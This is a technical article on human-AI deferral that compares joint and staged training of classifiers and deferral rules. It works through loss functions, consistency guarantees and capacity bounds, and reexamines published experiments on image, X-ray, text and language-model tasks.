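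Rare categories are the exception. The difference estimator's best accuracy there was 45.8%, compared with 44.3% for the threshold. Information about the expert may explain only part of this gap. The learned rules trained on held-out images with balanced categories, like the test set, while the threshold used the classifier's raw confidence. The difference estimator could therefore learn where the classifier was overconfident as well as where the expert was strong. The estimator of the expert's confidence, which did not learn from right and wrong answers, gained nothing over the threshold when half the cases were deferred. Recalibrating the classifier's confidence separately for each predicted category, on the same held-out images, would show how much of the gap is unrelated to the expert.

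Soen and colleagues ran each learned rule 11 times, and the results usually varied by about 0.1 points. But they retrained only the deferral rule, so this spread doesn't include variation from training a new classifier or expert, or from drawing new test images.

### Do language models need case-by-case rules?

A rule can use information about the expert without making a separate prediction for each case. *A Regime Theory of Controller Class Selection for LLM Action Decisions* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares coarse and fine rules for language models that can answer directly, look for evidence first, pass the question to a larger model or abstain. The simplest rule always takes the same action. The next sorts inputs into four to eight groups and picks one action for each group. The finest learns to use features such as the model's confidence to choose an action for each input.

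The loss used to score the rules combines wrong answers, the risk those answers pose and a small penalty for computation, so lower is better. Nested cross-validation kept the comparison fair by selecting a rule on one part of the data and scoring it on another.

| Dataset | Inputs | One action | Action per group | Case by case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS-Spam (text messages) | 1,114 | 0.0590 | 0.0590 | 0.0591 |
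| HallusionBench (misleading images) | 920 | 1.0000 | 0.9093 | 0.8970 |
| A-OKVQA (questions about photographs) | 1,145 | 0.4138 | 0.3902 | 0.3805 |
| FOLIO (logic puzzles) | 203 | 0.7520 | 0.7195 | 0.7546 |

Case-by-case rules performed best on the two image datasets, but grouping alone achieved 88% of the improvement on HallusionBench and 71% on A-OKVQA. On A-OKVQA, the selection step chose groups in 10 of 25 rounds. On SMS-Spam, another action would have been better for only 0.9% of the messages, so no rule could improve results much.

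On FOLIO, the case-by-case rules did slightly worse than always taking the same action. Jiang and colleagues also adapted two published deferral methods, one from Mozannar and Sontag's 2020 paper and one from a 2022 paper on post-hoc deferral. Both choose case by case and captured the gains on the image datasets, but on FOLIO their losses were 0.7478 and 0.7705, compared with 0.7195 for the grouped rule.

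Jiang and colleagues blame the small number of puzzles. They estimate how many cases a case-by-case rule needs before the data can reliably show whether it helps:

n = 2α(1 − α) ln(2/δ) / (qβ²).

Here α is the chance that the rule's score ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, β is how far α exceeds the break-even level, q is the share of cases sent elsewhere, and δ is the accepted chance of a wrong conclusion. Because β is squared, halving it quadruples the number of cases needed. For q = 30% and δ = 5%, the formula gives 23 cases for HallusionBench, 45 for A-OKVQA and about 1,900 for FOLIO, which has only 203 cases.

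The formula depends on the strong assumption that the share of wrong answers among redirected cases exceeds the break-even level by at least β. The FOLIO result is also fragile. A wrong answer there carries a penalty of 1.5, so the grouped rule's total advantage over a single fixed action equals the penalty for between four and five wrong answers. The reported spread covers variation across random seeds but not across samples of puzzles.

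More data does not help if the features carry no information about when the alternative does well. On 5,000 questions about text in photographs, Jiang and colleagues let the system either answer directly or copy words that text-recognition software had found in the image. A rule that chose between the two for each question, without access to the software's output, had a loss of 0.860, worse than the 0.846 from always copying. A rule that copied when the recognised text looked reliable, and otherwise used a learned fallback, reduced the loss to 0.821.

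### Choosing the baseline

When human accuracy varies little from case to case, information about the expert can add little. Suppose a radiologist's accuracy is between 83% and 87% on every film, the classifier's confidence equals its true chance of being right, and the system defers to the radiologist when that confidence is below 85%. This threshold makes the wrong choice only when the confidence lies between 85% and the radiologist's accuracy on that film, so each wrong choice lowers expected accuracy on the film by at most two points. If one film in ten has a confidence between 83% and 87%, the system loses at most 0.2 points of accuracy overall. If a joint model beats this threshold by two points, nearly all of the gain must come from its classifier.

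When skill varies by type of case, the baseline should be the comparison rule or a separate threshold for each type. The learned rules in the photograph experiments needed only the classifier's output, because a predicted dog breed shows that the photograph is in the specialist's area. A pneumonia classifier has only two labels, and neither indicates whether an X-ray is blurred or needs the patient's history. Its baseline therefore needs either recorded details, such as image quality, or a second model that takes the X-ray as input.

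To find out which situation applies, researchers can sort the validation films by type and classifier confidence, then compare the classifier's accuracy with the radiologist's in each group. If exactly one of them is right on 20% of the films in a group, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.2 / n) for n films, or 4.5 points with 100 films. A sample of 100 films is therefore enough to detect a 15-point advantage but not a two-point one. If the data don't show which is more accurate, merging similar groups is safer than fitting a finer rule.

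## How does joint training work, and when should it win?

The comparisons so far kept the classifier fixed and changed only the deferral rule. Joint training also lets the classifier adapt to the radiologist, which added 2.0 points in the example with three groups of films. With a joint loss, what the classifier learns from a film depends on whether the radiologist read it correctly. The main losses differ in how strong this dependence is, and one has almost none.

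### The mixture-of-experts loss

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced learning to defer with a loss that treats the classifier and the human as a "mixture of experts" in which only the classifier can learn. For each film, the model outputs label probabilities and a deferral probability π. The loss is

(1 − π) × (classifier's loss) + π × (expert's loss),

where each part is a log loss, −log(probability given to the correct label). At test time the system defers when π is above one half.

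When π = 0.9 for a film, the classifier's loss on that film gets only a tenth of its usual weight, so training fits the classifier mainly to the films the model won't defer. The part of the model that computes π also takes the classifier's output as an input, and training that part could distort the output. Madras and colleagues therefore suggest preventing this training from changing the classifier, so that it remains a good predictor on its own.

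If the expert's loss is the same on every film, the formula reduces to rejection learning, an older method that adds a fixed penalty for each deferral. Madras and colleagues also tried a staged alternative, which trains the classifier first and then defers when its score falls between two thresholds. The staged and joint approaches performed similarly with highly accurate simulated decision-makers. For decision-makers whose accuracy varied between subgroups, they used the joint model, because thresholds on the score alone cannot account for the subgroup.

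The loss has a flaw that is clear in Mozannar and Sontag's version for more than two labels, which compares the classifier's log loss with an expert loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Suppose the classifier is right on 90% of films of some type and the radiologist on 80%, so the classifier should handle them. Even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated, its average log loss is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.33, while the radiologist's average loss is 0.20, so minimising the total defers these films. The opposite can happen when a network memorises its training labels. Its log loss falls towards zero while the expert's loss stays the same, and the model learns never to defer, as it did in one of Mozannar and Sontag's tests.

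### Deferral as an extra label

Mozannar and Sontag avoided this mismatch by treating "defer" as one more label. The network produces a score for each of the K ordinary labels and one for deferral, and a softmax turns all K + 1 scores into probabilities. Write p_y for the probability given to the correct label and p_defer for the probability given to deferral. The cross-entropy loss for one film is

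−log p_y − [expert right] × log p_defer,

where the bracket is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. The system defers when p_defer is at least as large as every label's probability.

Suppose a chest X-ray shows pneumonia, and the network gives 50% to "pneumonia", 20% to "no pneumonia" and 30% to "defer". If the radiologist missed the pneumonia, the loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. If the radiologist was right, the loss is −ln 0.5 − ln 0.3 = 1.90. This second loss falls as the probabilities of "pneumonia" and "defer" rise, but together they can't exceed 100%, so its minimum is 1.39, when each is 50%.

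So on a film that the expert read correctly, the classifier still has to fit the label even if the system will defer. Mozannar and Sontag added a weight α to reduce this pressure:

−(α × [expert right] + [expert wrong]) × log p_y − [expert right] × log p_defer.

With α = 0.5, the loss in the example falls from 1.90 to 1.55 when the radiologist was right and stays at 0.69 when the radiologist was wrong. With α = 0, the classifier learns labels only from films the radiologist got wrong. Researchers usually try a few values of α and keep the one that gives the highest system accuracy on validation data.

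### One yes-or-no question per output

Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, replaced the softmax with a separate yes-or-no prediction for each output. Let s_k be the probability of "yes" for label k, and s_defer the probability that the expert is right. These probabilities need not add up to 100%. With ordinary log losses, the one-vs-all loss is

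−log s_y − Σ_{k ≠ y} log(1 − s_k) − log(s_defer if the expert was right, 1 − s_defer if not).

The last term trains a predictor of whether the expert will be right, and the other terms train an ordinary classifier. No term depends on both, so if they were separate networks, minimising this loss would train each independently and produce the comparison rule from staged training. The classifier can adapt to the expert only through layers it shares with the predictor, so a gain from this loss is weak evidence that the classifier has learned to complement the expert.

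Verma and Nalisnick mainly aimed to improve calibration. With the cross-entropy loss, the natural estimate of the expert's accuracy is p_defer / (1 − p_defer), which exceeds 100% whenever p_defer is above one half. In a simulation on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the estimate exceeded 100% for 39.4% of the test images. After they capped the estimates at 100%, the expected calibration error was 7.6%, compared with 3.0% for the one-vs-all loss.

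### No penalty where the expert is right

Mozannar and colleagues removed the pressure to fit the label on films that the expert reads correctly. Their loss uses the same softmax outputs as the cross-entropy loss, but adds the two probabilities before taking the logarithm:

−2 log(p_y + [expert right] × p_defer).

If the expert was wrong, only the correct label lowers the loss. If the expert was right, the correct label and deferral count equally. The table compares the two losses for the film with pneumonia.

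| Output: pneumonia / no pneumonia / defer | Cross-entropy, expert right | Cross-entropy, expert wrong | 2023 loss, expert right | 2023 loss, expert wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 20% / 30% | 1.90 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 1.39 |
| 90% / 5% / 5% | 3.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 5% / 5% / 90% | 3.10 | 3.00 | 0.10 | 5.99 |

When the radiologist is right, the system answers correctly in all three rows. But the cross-entropy loss is higher for a confident correct label or a confident deferral than for the undecided output in the top row. The 2023 loss is close to zero for both confident outputs, so the classifier doesn't have to learn to label films that the system defers.

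A classifier trained this way may do badly on much of the data, and it learns little from the deferred films. Mozannar and colleagues therefore mix in an ordinary classification loss, with a weight also called α that plays a different role from the 2020 α. After training, they search for the deferral threshold that gives the highest system accuracy on validation data. A fair experiment tunes both this threshold and the comparison rule's offset in this way.

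### What the losses guarantee

Researchers call a loss consistent if minimising it gives the optimal classifier and deferral rule when data and model capacity are unlimited. To see why the cross-entropy loss with α = 1 is consistent, go back to the film with a 30% chance of pneumonia and a radiologist who is right 85% of the time. Averaged over many such films, the loss is

−0.70 log p_no − 0.30 log p_yes − 0.85 log p_defer,

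where p_no and p_yes are the probabilities of the two labels. A sum of this form is smallest when the probabilities are proportional to the weights. The weights add up to 1.85, so the best outputs are about 38%, 16% and 46%. The system defers because 0.85 is larger than 0.70, which is exactly the comparison that the optimal rule makes.

Changing α changes the weights, and Verma and Nalisnick note that the loss is consistent only when α = 1. Suppose the most likely label is right 90% of the time and the radiologist is right 80% of the time, whatever the true label. The label's weight is then 0.9 × (0.8α + 0.2). With α = 1 this is 0.90, above the radiologist's 0.80, so the system correctly labels the film itself. With α = 0.5 it is 0.54, so the system defers and loses ten points of accuracy on such films. Moving the deferral threshold after training can recover some of the lost accuracy.

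Consistency guarantees little for a model that cannot represent the optimal rule. Realizable consistency is a different guarantee that covers limited models in one case. If the model can represent a classifier and deferral rule that together make no mistakes, minimising the loss finds such a pair. The 2023 loss has this property for models whose scores can all be multiplied by any constant, such as linear models and many neural networks. Scaling up a perfect pair's scores moves p_y towards 1 on every kept film and p_defer towards 1 on every deferred film, so the loss approaches zero. The cross-entropy loss stays above 1.39 wherever the expert is right, so its minimum can lie at a pair that makes mistakes.

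| Method | Consistent | Realizable-consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | No | Yes |
| Cross-entropy, α = 1 | Yes | No |
| One-vs-all | Yes | No |
| 2023 loss | Yes | Yes |
| Comparison rule | Yes | No |

Mozannar and colleagues could not settle whether their loss was Bayes-consistent. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) proved that it is in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, which places it in a larger family of losses that are both realizable H-consistent and Bayes-consistent. In *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), the same researchers extended the family to several experts, but the proof of realizable consistency no longer covers the logarithmic version. They also derived losses with both guarantees for staged training, in which the classifier is already fixed. These guarantees concern the choice among the available predictors,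 so the classifier may still be a poor match for the expert.

The last row of the table matters most for judging reported gains. Mozannar and Sontag state that the comparison rule is also consistent, so consistency gives a joint loss no advantage over it. Any gain over a properly built comparison rule must come from limited capacity, limited data or differences in how well training minimises each loss.

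### Two groups and a straight line

Mozannar and Sontag used an example to show how limited capacity can favour joint training. In it, the classifier and the deferral rule must both be linear, so with two measurements per film, the boundary of each is a straight line.

The films fall into two groups. The radiologist labels every film in the larger group correctly, but no straight line separates its healthy films from its diseased ones. A complicated curve would separate some of them, and a flexible model could learn that curve from enough data. Separating the rest requires information that is not in the film, so no amount of data would help. In the smaller group, a straight line separates healthy films from diseased ones well.

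Training a classifier alone finds the line that makes the fewest mistakes over all films. The larger group shifts this line away from the one that would suit the smaller group, so it fits neither group. The best joint solution uses one line to separate the groups and defer the larger one, and a second line to classify the smaller one.

Some invented numbers show what this is worth. Suppose 60% of the films are in the larger group:

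| | Accuracy on larger group | Accuracy on smaller group | Classifier alone | System, deferring larger group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained alone | 65% | 75% | 69% | 90% |
| Jointly trained classifier | 50% | 95% | 68% | 98% |

The jointly trained classifier is slightly worse on its own, but its system is eight points more accurate than the staged one. Calibration and an offset cannot close this gap, because the staged system already defers the right films. A more flexible classifier could close it by following one line in the smaller group and a different boundary in the larger one. It would then reach 95% on the smaller group without any information about the radiologist.

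The choice of loss matters even here. In a simulation of this kind with linear models, Mozannar and Sontag's cross-entropy loss beat the comparison rule only with α = 0. With larger values, training still fitted the classifier to films the expert could handle, and the joint model did no better than the staged one.

A method can also reach the joint solution by repeating staged steps. Mozannar and colleagues describe an earlier approach that repeatedly refits the classifier on the training cases where it does better than the human, then learns a deferral rule for the finished classifier. Charusaie and colleagues report that this approach matched the cross-entropy loss in experiments. A hospital that can retrain its classifier but prefers ordinary training losses may therefore get part of the benefit of joint training.

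### Finding the best pair is hard

Finding the best pair of lines is computationally hard in general, though it is easy to see in a drawing with two groups. Mozannar and colleagues studied problems with two labels in which some linear classifier and linear deferral rule together make no mistakes. They proved that, unless NP = RP, no efficient algorithm can always find a pair that does even slightly better than a coin flip. NP = RP would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for a huge class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. By contrast, when a single linear classifier can label every case correctly, linear programming finds one efficiently.

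The proof turns a known hard problem into a deferral problem. Suppose a film shows disease only if it lies on the positive side of both of two lines, and suppose the expert always answers "healthy". A perfect system defers every film on the negative side of one line, where "healthy" is correct, and classifies the rest with the other line. An algorithm that could find a good pair of lines would then learn the region where their positive sides overlap. Earlier work showed that learning such a region is hard, even to an accuracy only slightly above chance.

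The theorem also rules out a convex loss that is guaranteed to find the perfect linear pair, because training can reliably minimise a convex loss without getting stuck in a poor local minimum. The cross-entropy loss is convex in the scores but lacks that guarantee. The 2023 loss has the guarantee, but training may stop at a poor solution because the loss is not convex.

A problem that is hard in the worst case can still be solvable on typical data. On synthetic data for which a perfect linear pair existed, gradient descent on the 2023 loss came close to zero error, while the comparison rule and the older joint losses did not. Mozannar and colleagues also wrote the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, which an exact solver can handle for datasets of moderate size. The program has two yes-or-no variables per training film, one for whether the classifier is wrong and one for whether the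 system defers. It can also include a limit on the deferral rate as a constraint.

Staged training avoids the joint search by solving two ordinary classification problems in turn. On real data, a joint model can therefore perform worse than a staged one even if a better joint solution exists, because training does not find it.

### How large can the gap be?

Charusaie and colleagues bounded the worst-case gap between joint and staged training for problems with two labels. They measured the flexibility of a family of models by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases for which the family can produce every possible combination of labels. For straight lines in a plane, it is three. If d_H is the VC dimension of the classifiers and d_R that of the deferral rules, the bound is

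1 / (d_H + 1) ≤ worst-case gap ≤ d_R / d_H.

In a small example that explains the lower bound, each film has two yes-or-no features and shows pneumonia when exactly one is present. The four types of film are almost equally common. A linear classifier can label any three types correctly but never all four, so one trained alone gets the rarest type wrong. The radiologist also misreads the rarest type but always reads the most common type correctly. Staged training therefore has an error of at least about 25%, because nobody reads the rarest type correctly. Joint training can produce a classifier that mislabels only the most common type and defers those films to the radiologist, so the system makes no errors. The gap is about 25 points, or 1 / (3 + 1).

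With classifiers of VC dimension 1,000 and deferral rules of dimension 10, the worst-case gap is bounded between 0.1 and 1 point. When both dimensions are 10, the bounds are 9 and 100 points, a range too wide to be of much use. The upper bound also applies only to the most favourable families of models with the given dimensions, so it does not guarantee a small gap for a particular neural network. Both bounds assume that each method has ample data and minimises its true error exactly.

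A step in the proof gives a limit that is easier to use. Take the best joint system and replace its classifier with the one trained alone, keeping the joint system's deferral rule. Only the answers on the kept films change. The best staged rule does at least as well as this hybrid, so

joint gain ≤ share of all films that the joint system keeps and the separately trained classifier gets wrong.

In the example with two groups, the joint system keeps 40% of the films, and the classifier trained alone is wrong on a quarter of those, so joint training can add at most 10 points. It added 8. If a stronger classifier were right on 98% of the kept films, joint training could add at most 0.8 points. This limit assumes that the staged system uses the best available deferral rule. A joint model can beat a badly tuned staged system by more than the limit, but the excess comes from the staged system's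 poor deferral.

Researchers can run the same swap in an experiment. If the joint system's accuracy barely drops when they replace its classifier with the separately trained one, the system's lead does not come from a classifier that complements the expert.

### Varying the size of the classifier

Charusaie and colleagues used CIFAR-10 to test the effect of classifier capacity. Their simulated expert was perfect on five of the ten categories and guessed at random on the others. The classifier was a small network with two convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones. They tried eight classifier sizes, from one to 100 channels per convolutional layer, and kept the network for the deferral rule at the largest size. They trained each system ten times.

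The joint model's lead shrank as the classifier grew, as the theory predicts. The limit above may explain why the effect can be large in this setting. If the joint system keeps the half of the images that the expert cannot handle, and the separately trained classifier is right on 60% of those, joint training can raise overall accuracy by at most 20 points. If the classifier is right on 95% of them, the most it can add is 2.5 points.

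Some of the gap may have come from poor deferral in the staged baseline. Charusaie and colleagues chose α for the joint model from four values on validation data, but the staged system used the comparison rule, and their description mentions neither calibration nor a tuned offset. Any part of the gap due to poor deferral could also change with the size of the network. They deliberately used a simple architecture because stronger networks come close to perfect accuracy on CIFAR-10 and leave little gap to measure. This also limits how far the results carry over to the networks that people would actually use.

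### When few films have an expert's reading

Limited data can favour either approach. Mozannar and Sontag argue that scarce training data should hurt the comparison rule more than their joint method, because the rule needs two networks and the joint method needs only one. They report that their method's lead is larger on small training sets. But a staged system can also share a network. Raghu and colleagues' error predictors, for example, were small networks built on the representation that a larger one had already learned.

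Staged training becomes more competitive when most films have a reference label but no reading from the expert. A hospital might have 100,000 labelled films, of which a particular radiologist has read 1,000. Staged training can fit the classifier to all 100,000 and use the 1,000 readings only for the deferral rule. Plain joint training can use only the 1,000 films the radiologist has read, because its loss depends on whether the expert was right.

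Charusaie and colleagues derived error bounds for both approaches, assuming that the family of classifiers contains the optimal one. The part of the bound that comes from learning the classifier shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of films. With 100 times as many films, this part is about ten times smaller for the staged system. The part that comes from learning the deferral rule still depends on the 1,000 readings, so more labeled films cannot entirely replace the radiologist's readings.

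Using the largest network, they then varied the share of CIFAR-10 training images that had an answer from the simulated expert. Staged training was more accurate than joint training when fewer than half the images had an expert's answer. Training the joint model first on ordinary labels and then on the expert's answers narrowed the gap, but it was still less accurate than the staged system when answers were scarce.

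Joint training can use the remaining films if researchers estimate whether the expert would be wrong on each one. Mozannar and Sontag trained a model to predict this, applied it to the images without an expert's answer, and trained the joint model on the result. This worked well in their test, but it requires the same kind of second model as the comparison rule, so errors in that model affect both approaches.

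Researchers can also choose which films the expert reads. Charusaie and colleagues propose keeping several models of the expert's errors that all fit the readings so far, and having the expert read only the films on which those models disagree. For a target error ε, the number of readings then grows roughly with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε². Cutting the target error to a tenth would multiply the number of readings by about 100 under random selection, but add only a modest number under this method. The guarantee assumes that the film alone determines whether the expert will be wrong, which is unrealistic for a radiologist who tires or consults a patient's history. A staged system could use the same selected readings to train its second model.

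### Should the gain shrink with stronger classifiers?

The theory and the experiment on model size both imply that the advantage of joint training over a good comparison rule should shrink as classifiers get stronger. More labelled films without expert readings should have a similar effect, because they improve the staged classifier and leave plain joint training unchanged. The prediction does not apply to an own-confidence threshold, which can defer the wrong films when the expert is a specialist, however good the classifier is.

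Pretrained networks are an important case, since few hospitals train an image model from scratch. They do not automatically remove the limit on capacity, because researchers often freeze most of the network and train only a linear last layer. Mozannar and colleagues did this with DenseNet121, an image network, in one of their tests. That last layer receives 1,024 features, so for two labels its VC dimension is about 1,025 and the lower bound on the worst-case gap is only 0.1 points. If the deferral rule is linear in the same features, however, the upper bound is 100 points, which is the largest gap possible. How much joint training can add then depends on how many of the kept films the last layer gets wrong.

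Mao and colleagues (2024) compared six versions of the joint losses on three datasets with human answers. They used a pretrained image network for CIFAR-10H, a network on top of pretrained text features for hate speech, and a linear model for predicting whether defendants would reoffend (COMPASS).

| Dataset | Lowest system accuracy | Highest system accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 96.25% | 96.80% |
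| Hate speech | 91.60% | 92.20% |
| COMPASS | 66.00% | 66.83% |

The losses differ in their guarantees, but the best and worst are less than one point apart on every dataset. COMPASS has about 200 test cases, so a difference of 0.83 points there is fewer than two cases, and each figure averages only three runs. The comparison had no staged baseline, so it cannot show whether joint training helped. On CIFAR-10H, even the weakest joint loss left the system with less than 4% error, so no other method could improve accuracy by more than 4 points.

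To test the prediction directly, researchers would keep the data and the expert fixed, substitute progressively stronger classifiers, and retune the comparison rule each time. They would also need to report the separately trained classifier's accuracy on the films that the joint system does not defer. Without that figure, the joint system's lead could shrink only because the stronger classifier's confidence was better calibrated, or because the whole system had few errors left to correct.

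## How large were the advantages first reported?

A handful of papers published between 2020 and 2022 first reported that joint training beat confidence baselines. The baselines ranged from a plain threshold on the model's own confidence to the full comparison rule, and some were tuned far more than others.

Mozannar and Sontag ran the widest set of experiments. Their main baseline was the comparison rule, which is built from two separate networks and which they credited to Raghu and colleagues. The table gives the joint model's lead over this rule in points of system accuracy.

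| Experiment | Expert | Joint model's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data, linear models | Simulated, strong on one of two groups | 6.39 |
| CIFAR-10, 2,000 training images | Simulated, perfect on 5 of 10 categories | 7.79 |
| CIFAR-10, all training images | Simulated, perfect on 1 to 10 categories | 1.01 on average |
| CIFAR-100 | Simulated, strong on 30 to 90 of 100 categories | 1.60 on average |
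| CIFAR-10H | Drawn from human labels | 1.20 |
| Hate speech | Simulated, accuracy depends on dialect | −0.18 to 0.49 |

### Linear models on synthetic data

In each of 200 trials, Mozannar and Sontag generated two groups of points with random sizes, centres and spreads. They used 1,000 points for training and 1,000 for testing. The expert used the best possible boundary for one group, and every classifier and deferral rule had to be linear.

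The joint model led by 6.39 points (95% interval 3.71 to 9.06). Mozannar and Sontag tried α = 0, 0.5 and 1, and only α = 0 beat the comparison rule, so the consistent version (α = 1) had no lead.

Mozannar and Sontag reported results for the best of the three values of α and mentioned no validation data for choosing it. Picking the best of three cannot explain a six-point gap averaged over 200 trials, but a user would need validation data to know that α = 0 was the right choice.

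Most of this lead probably comes from a specialised classifier. Mozannar and Sontag also built an ideal system that knew which group each point belonged to and trained its classifier only on the group the expert was not suited to. The joint model did as well as this system, with a difference of 0.22 points and an interval of −1.71 to 2.15.

### Photographs with simulated experts

For CIFAR-10, Mozannar and Sontag simulated ten experts. The first was perfect on one category and guessed on the other nine, the second was perfect on two, and so on. They deliberately weakened the classifier by using a smaller network and leaving out data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). On its own, it classified 90.47% of test images correctly, whereas a tuned network of the same type can reach 96.2%. They wanted to compare methods for a fixed model rather than maximize accuracy, but a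 weaker classifier also leaves more errors for joint training to remove.

| Categories the expert knows | Joint, α = 0.5 | Joint, α = 1 | Comparison rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.92% | 90.41% | 90.47% |
| 3 | 91.94% | 91.47% | 90.71% |
| 6 | 96.03% | 95.06% | 94.15% |
| 9 | 99.00% | 97.70% | 98.05% |
| Average over all ten experts | 95.06% | 94.53% | 94.07% |

The reported lead of about one point was obtained with α = 0.5. With α = 1, the lead is about half a point, and the comparison rule does better when the expert knows eight or nine categories. Mozannar and Sontag explain that a smaller α makes the system defer whenever the expert is likely to be right, even if the classifier would be right too. This does no harm when the expert is perfect on some categories and guesses on the rest, but few human experts are like that.

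The two methods also received different tuning. In the guide to their method, Mozannar and Sontag recommend choosing α and a deferral threshold together on validation data. They describe neither calibration nor an offset for the comparison rule on photographs. They trained the networks to fit the training images perfectly, which tends to make confidence too high.

The experiment with fewer training images shows how much difference this may have made. With 2,000 images and an expert who knew five categories, the joint model scored 70.12% and the comparison rule 62.33%, a gap of 7.79 points (the paper prints 7.89). Mozannar and Sontag attribute the gap to the comparison rule's need for a second network. The deferral rates they report for each system suggest a further cause.

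| Training images | Deferral rate, joint | Deferral rate, comparison rule | Classifier accuracy on kept images, joint | Classifier accuracy on kept images, comparison rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 74% | 31% | 63% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 64% | 27% | 72% | 59% |
| 10,000 | 53% | 34% | 82% | 79% |
| 50,000 | 29% | 28% | 95% | 92% |

The comparison rule deferred about 30% of images no matter how poor its classifier was. With 1,000 training images, the classifier was right on only half the images it kept. A calibrated classifier would have reported low confidence on many of those images, so the rule would have deferred far more. This would probably have reduced the joint model's 7.79-point lead, though the published figures don't show by how much. With all 50,000 training images, the two systems deferred at almost the same rate, and the joint model led by 0.88 points.

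Using one network instead of two does not seem to matter when data are plentiful. Mozannar and Sontag also tried the joint loss with separate networks for the classifier and the deferral score, and got identical results.

On CIFAR-100, with data augmentation, the classifier alone reached 79.28% accuracy. The simulated experts were right 94% of the time on the categories they knew and guessed on the others. With α = 1, the joint model's lead over the comparison rule peaked at 2.43 points, for an expert who knew 70 categories. The lead was below 0.2 points for experts who knew 10 or 20, and the comparison rule was 0.15 points ahead when the expert knew all 100. That expert is equally accurate on every image and so has no particular strengths for a classifier to adapt to.

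The comparison rule again deferred less than the joint model for every expert. With the expert who knew 70 categories, it deferred 20% of images, while the joint model deferred 38%. An overconfident classifier would produce this pattern, so an offset might have closed some of the gap here as well. With the expert who knew 10 categories, both systems scored slightly below the 79.28% the network reached on its own.

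### An expert drawn from human labels

CIFAR-10H has about fifty human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Mozannar and Sontag simulated an average person by drawing one of these labels at random for each image. They used the expert answers for half of the images in training and tested on the other half, with ten random splits. The 50,000 ordinary training images had correct labels but no expert answers, so the joint method first predicted which ones the expert would get wrong.

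| System | System accuracy | Deferral rate | Classifier accuracy on kept images | Expert accuracy on deferred images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint model | 96.29% | 48% | 99.2% | 93.2% |
| Comparison rule | 95.09% | 21% | 96.1% | 90.9% |

The simulated person alone was right on 95.22% of images, 0.13 points more than the comparison rule. A tuned rule should do at least as well as the person, because it could defer every image, so the shortfall suggests that nobody tuned the cut-off. Chance could also explain it, since the rule's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.40 points across splits. Deferring every image would have reduced the joint model's lead from 1.20 to 1.07 points.

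The other columns give stronger evidence that the rule kept too many images. Together with the person's overall accuracy, they imply that the person would have been right on about 96.3% of the images the rule kept. The classifier was right on 96.1% of them, so the rule gained nothing on average by keeping them. On the images the joint model kept, the person would have been right about 97.1% of the time, compared with 99.2% for the classifier.

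The comparison rule's deferral rate also had a standard deviation of 5.9 points across splits, compared with 1.5 for the joint model. Choosing an offset on validation data would have been an easy way to correct a cut-off that varied this much.

### Tweets and chest X-rays

The hate-speech experiment used 24,783 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. Mozannar and Sontag simulated three experts whose accuracy could depend on whether a language model classified a tweet as African-American English. They also tested a staged system that was given each expert's true accuracy and each tweet's dialect, which makes it the comparison rule with a perfect estimate of the expert.

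| Expert | Joint model | Comparison rule | Staged, expert's accuracy known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate on all tweets | 93.36% | 93.22% | 93.57% |
| Less accurate on African-American English | 92.91% | 92.42% | 93.22% |
| Less accurate on other tweets | 90.42% | 90.60% | 91.09% |

The main text quotes only the middle row, which shows the largest lead. With the third expert, the comparison rule was slightly ahead. The staged system that was given the expert's accuracy did best in all three cases, so a better estimate of that accuracy helped more here than joint training did. Mozannar and Sontag concluded that both approaches were performing about as well as possible.

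Mozannar and Sontag treated the baselines most fairly in their chest X-ray experiment. They used CheXpert, a collection of more than 224,000 X-rays, and considered five conditions, such as an enlarged heart. The simulated experts were usually more accurate on X-rays that show a support device, such as a pacemaker. Mozannar and Sontag calibrated the baselines with temperature scaling and compared all methods at every deferral rate, which serves the same purpose as tuning an offset. They chose the joint model's α on validation data, separately for each condition.

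They measured performance by AU-ROC, the chance that the system gives a random X-ray with the condition a higher score than a random one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect system scores 1. With an expert who was always right when a device was visible and right 70% of the time otherwise, the joint model's best AU-ROC was 0.016 to 0.043 higher than the comparison rule's, depending on the condition. When AU-ROC was averaged over all deferral rates, the joint model's lead ranged from 0.001 to 0.032 across seven simulated experts.

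Mozannar and Sontag also tested a weaker baseline, an own-confidence threshold, and the joint model's lead over it was roughly twice as large as its lead over the stronger baseline. When the expert was equally accurate on all X-rays, however, the two baselines performed the same, as theory predicts.

These leads do not necessarily mean higher system accuracy. Most X-rays do not show a given condition, so the classifier is very confident when it predicts "absent", and the own-confidence threshold never deferred those predictions. When the classifier confidently predicts "absent" for an X-ray that does show the condition, the mistake lowers AU-ROC a lot but counts as only one error in accuracy. On the X-rays that each system did not defer, the own-confidence threshold had the best accuracy.

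On X-rays, the joint model kept its lead as the training set grew, because it continued to improve while the baselines levelled off. On CIFAR-10, the lead shrank with more data. The X-ray result is hard to explain by poor calibration alone.

### Joint and staged training with human answers

*Learning to Complement Humans* (Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, 2020) compared joint and staged versions of the same systems on two tasks, using people's real answers. The first task was to sort galaxies into five classes. The human answer came from a single volunteer, and the correct label was the consensus of more than 30. The second was to find breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, using 127 tissue slides. Pathologists working under time pressure gave the human answers, and a pathologist with unlimited time gave the correct ones.

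Wilder and colleagues' main staged system closely resembles the comparison rule. Its three models predict the correct label, the human's answer, and the correct label given the human's answer. The system consults the human when the expected benefit exceeds the cost, and it can overrule the human's answer. Wilder and colleagues calibrated each model by fitting a curve from its scores to probabilities. The joint version has the same parts and type of calibration, but they trained all its models together, using one loss for team performance.

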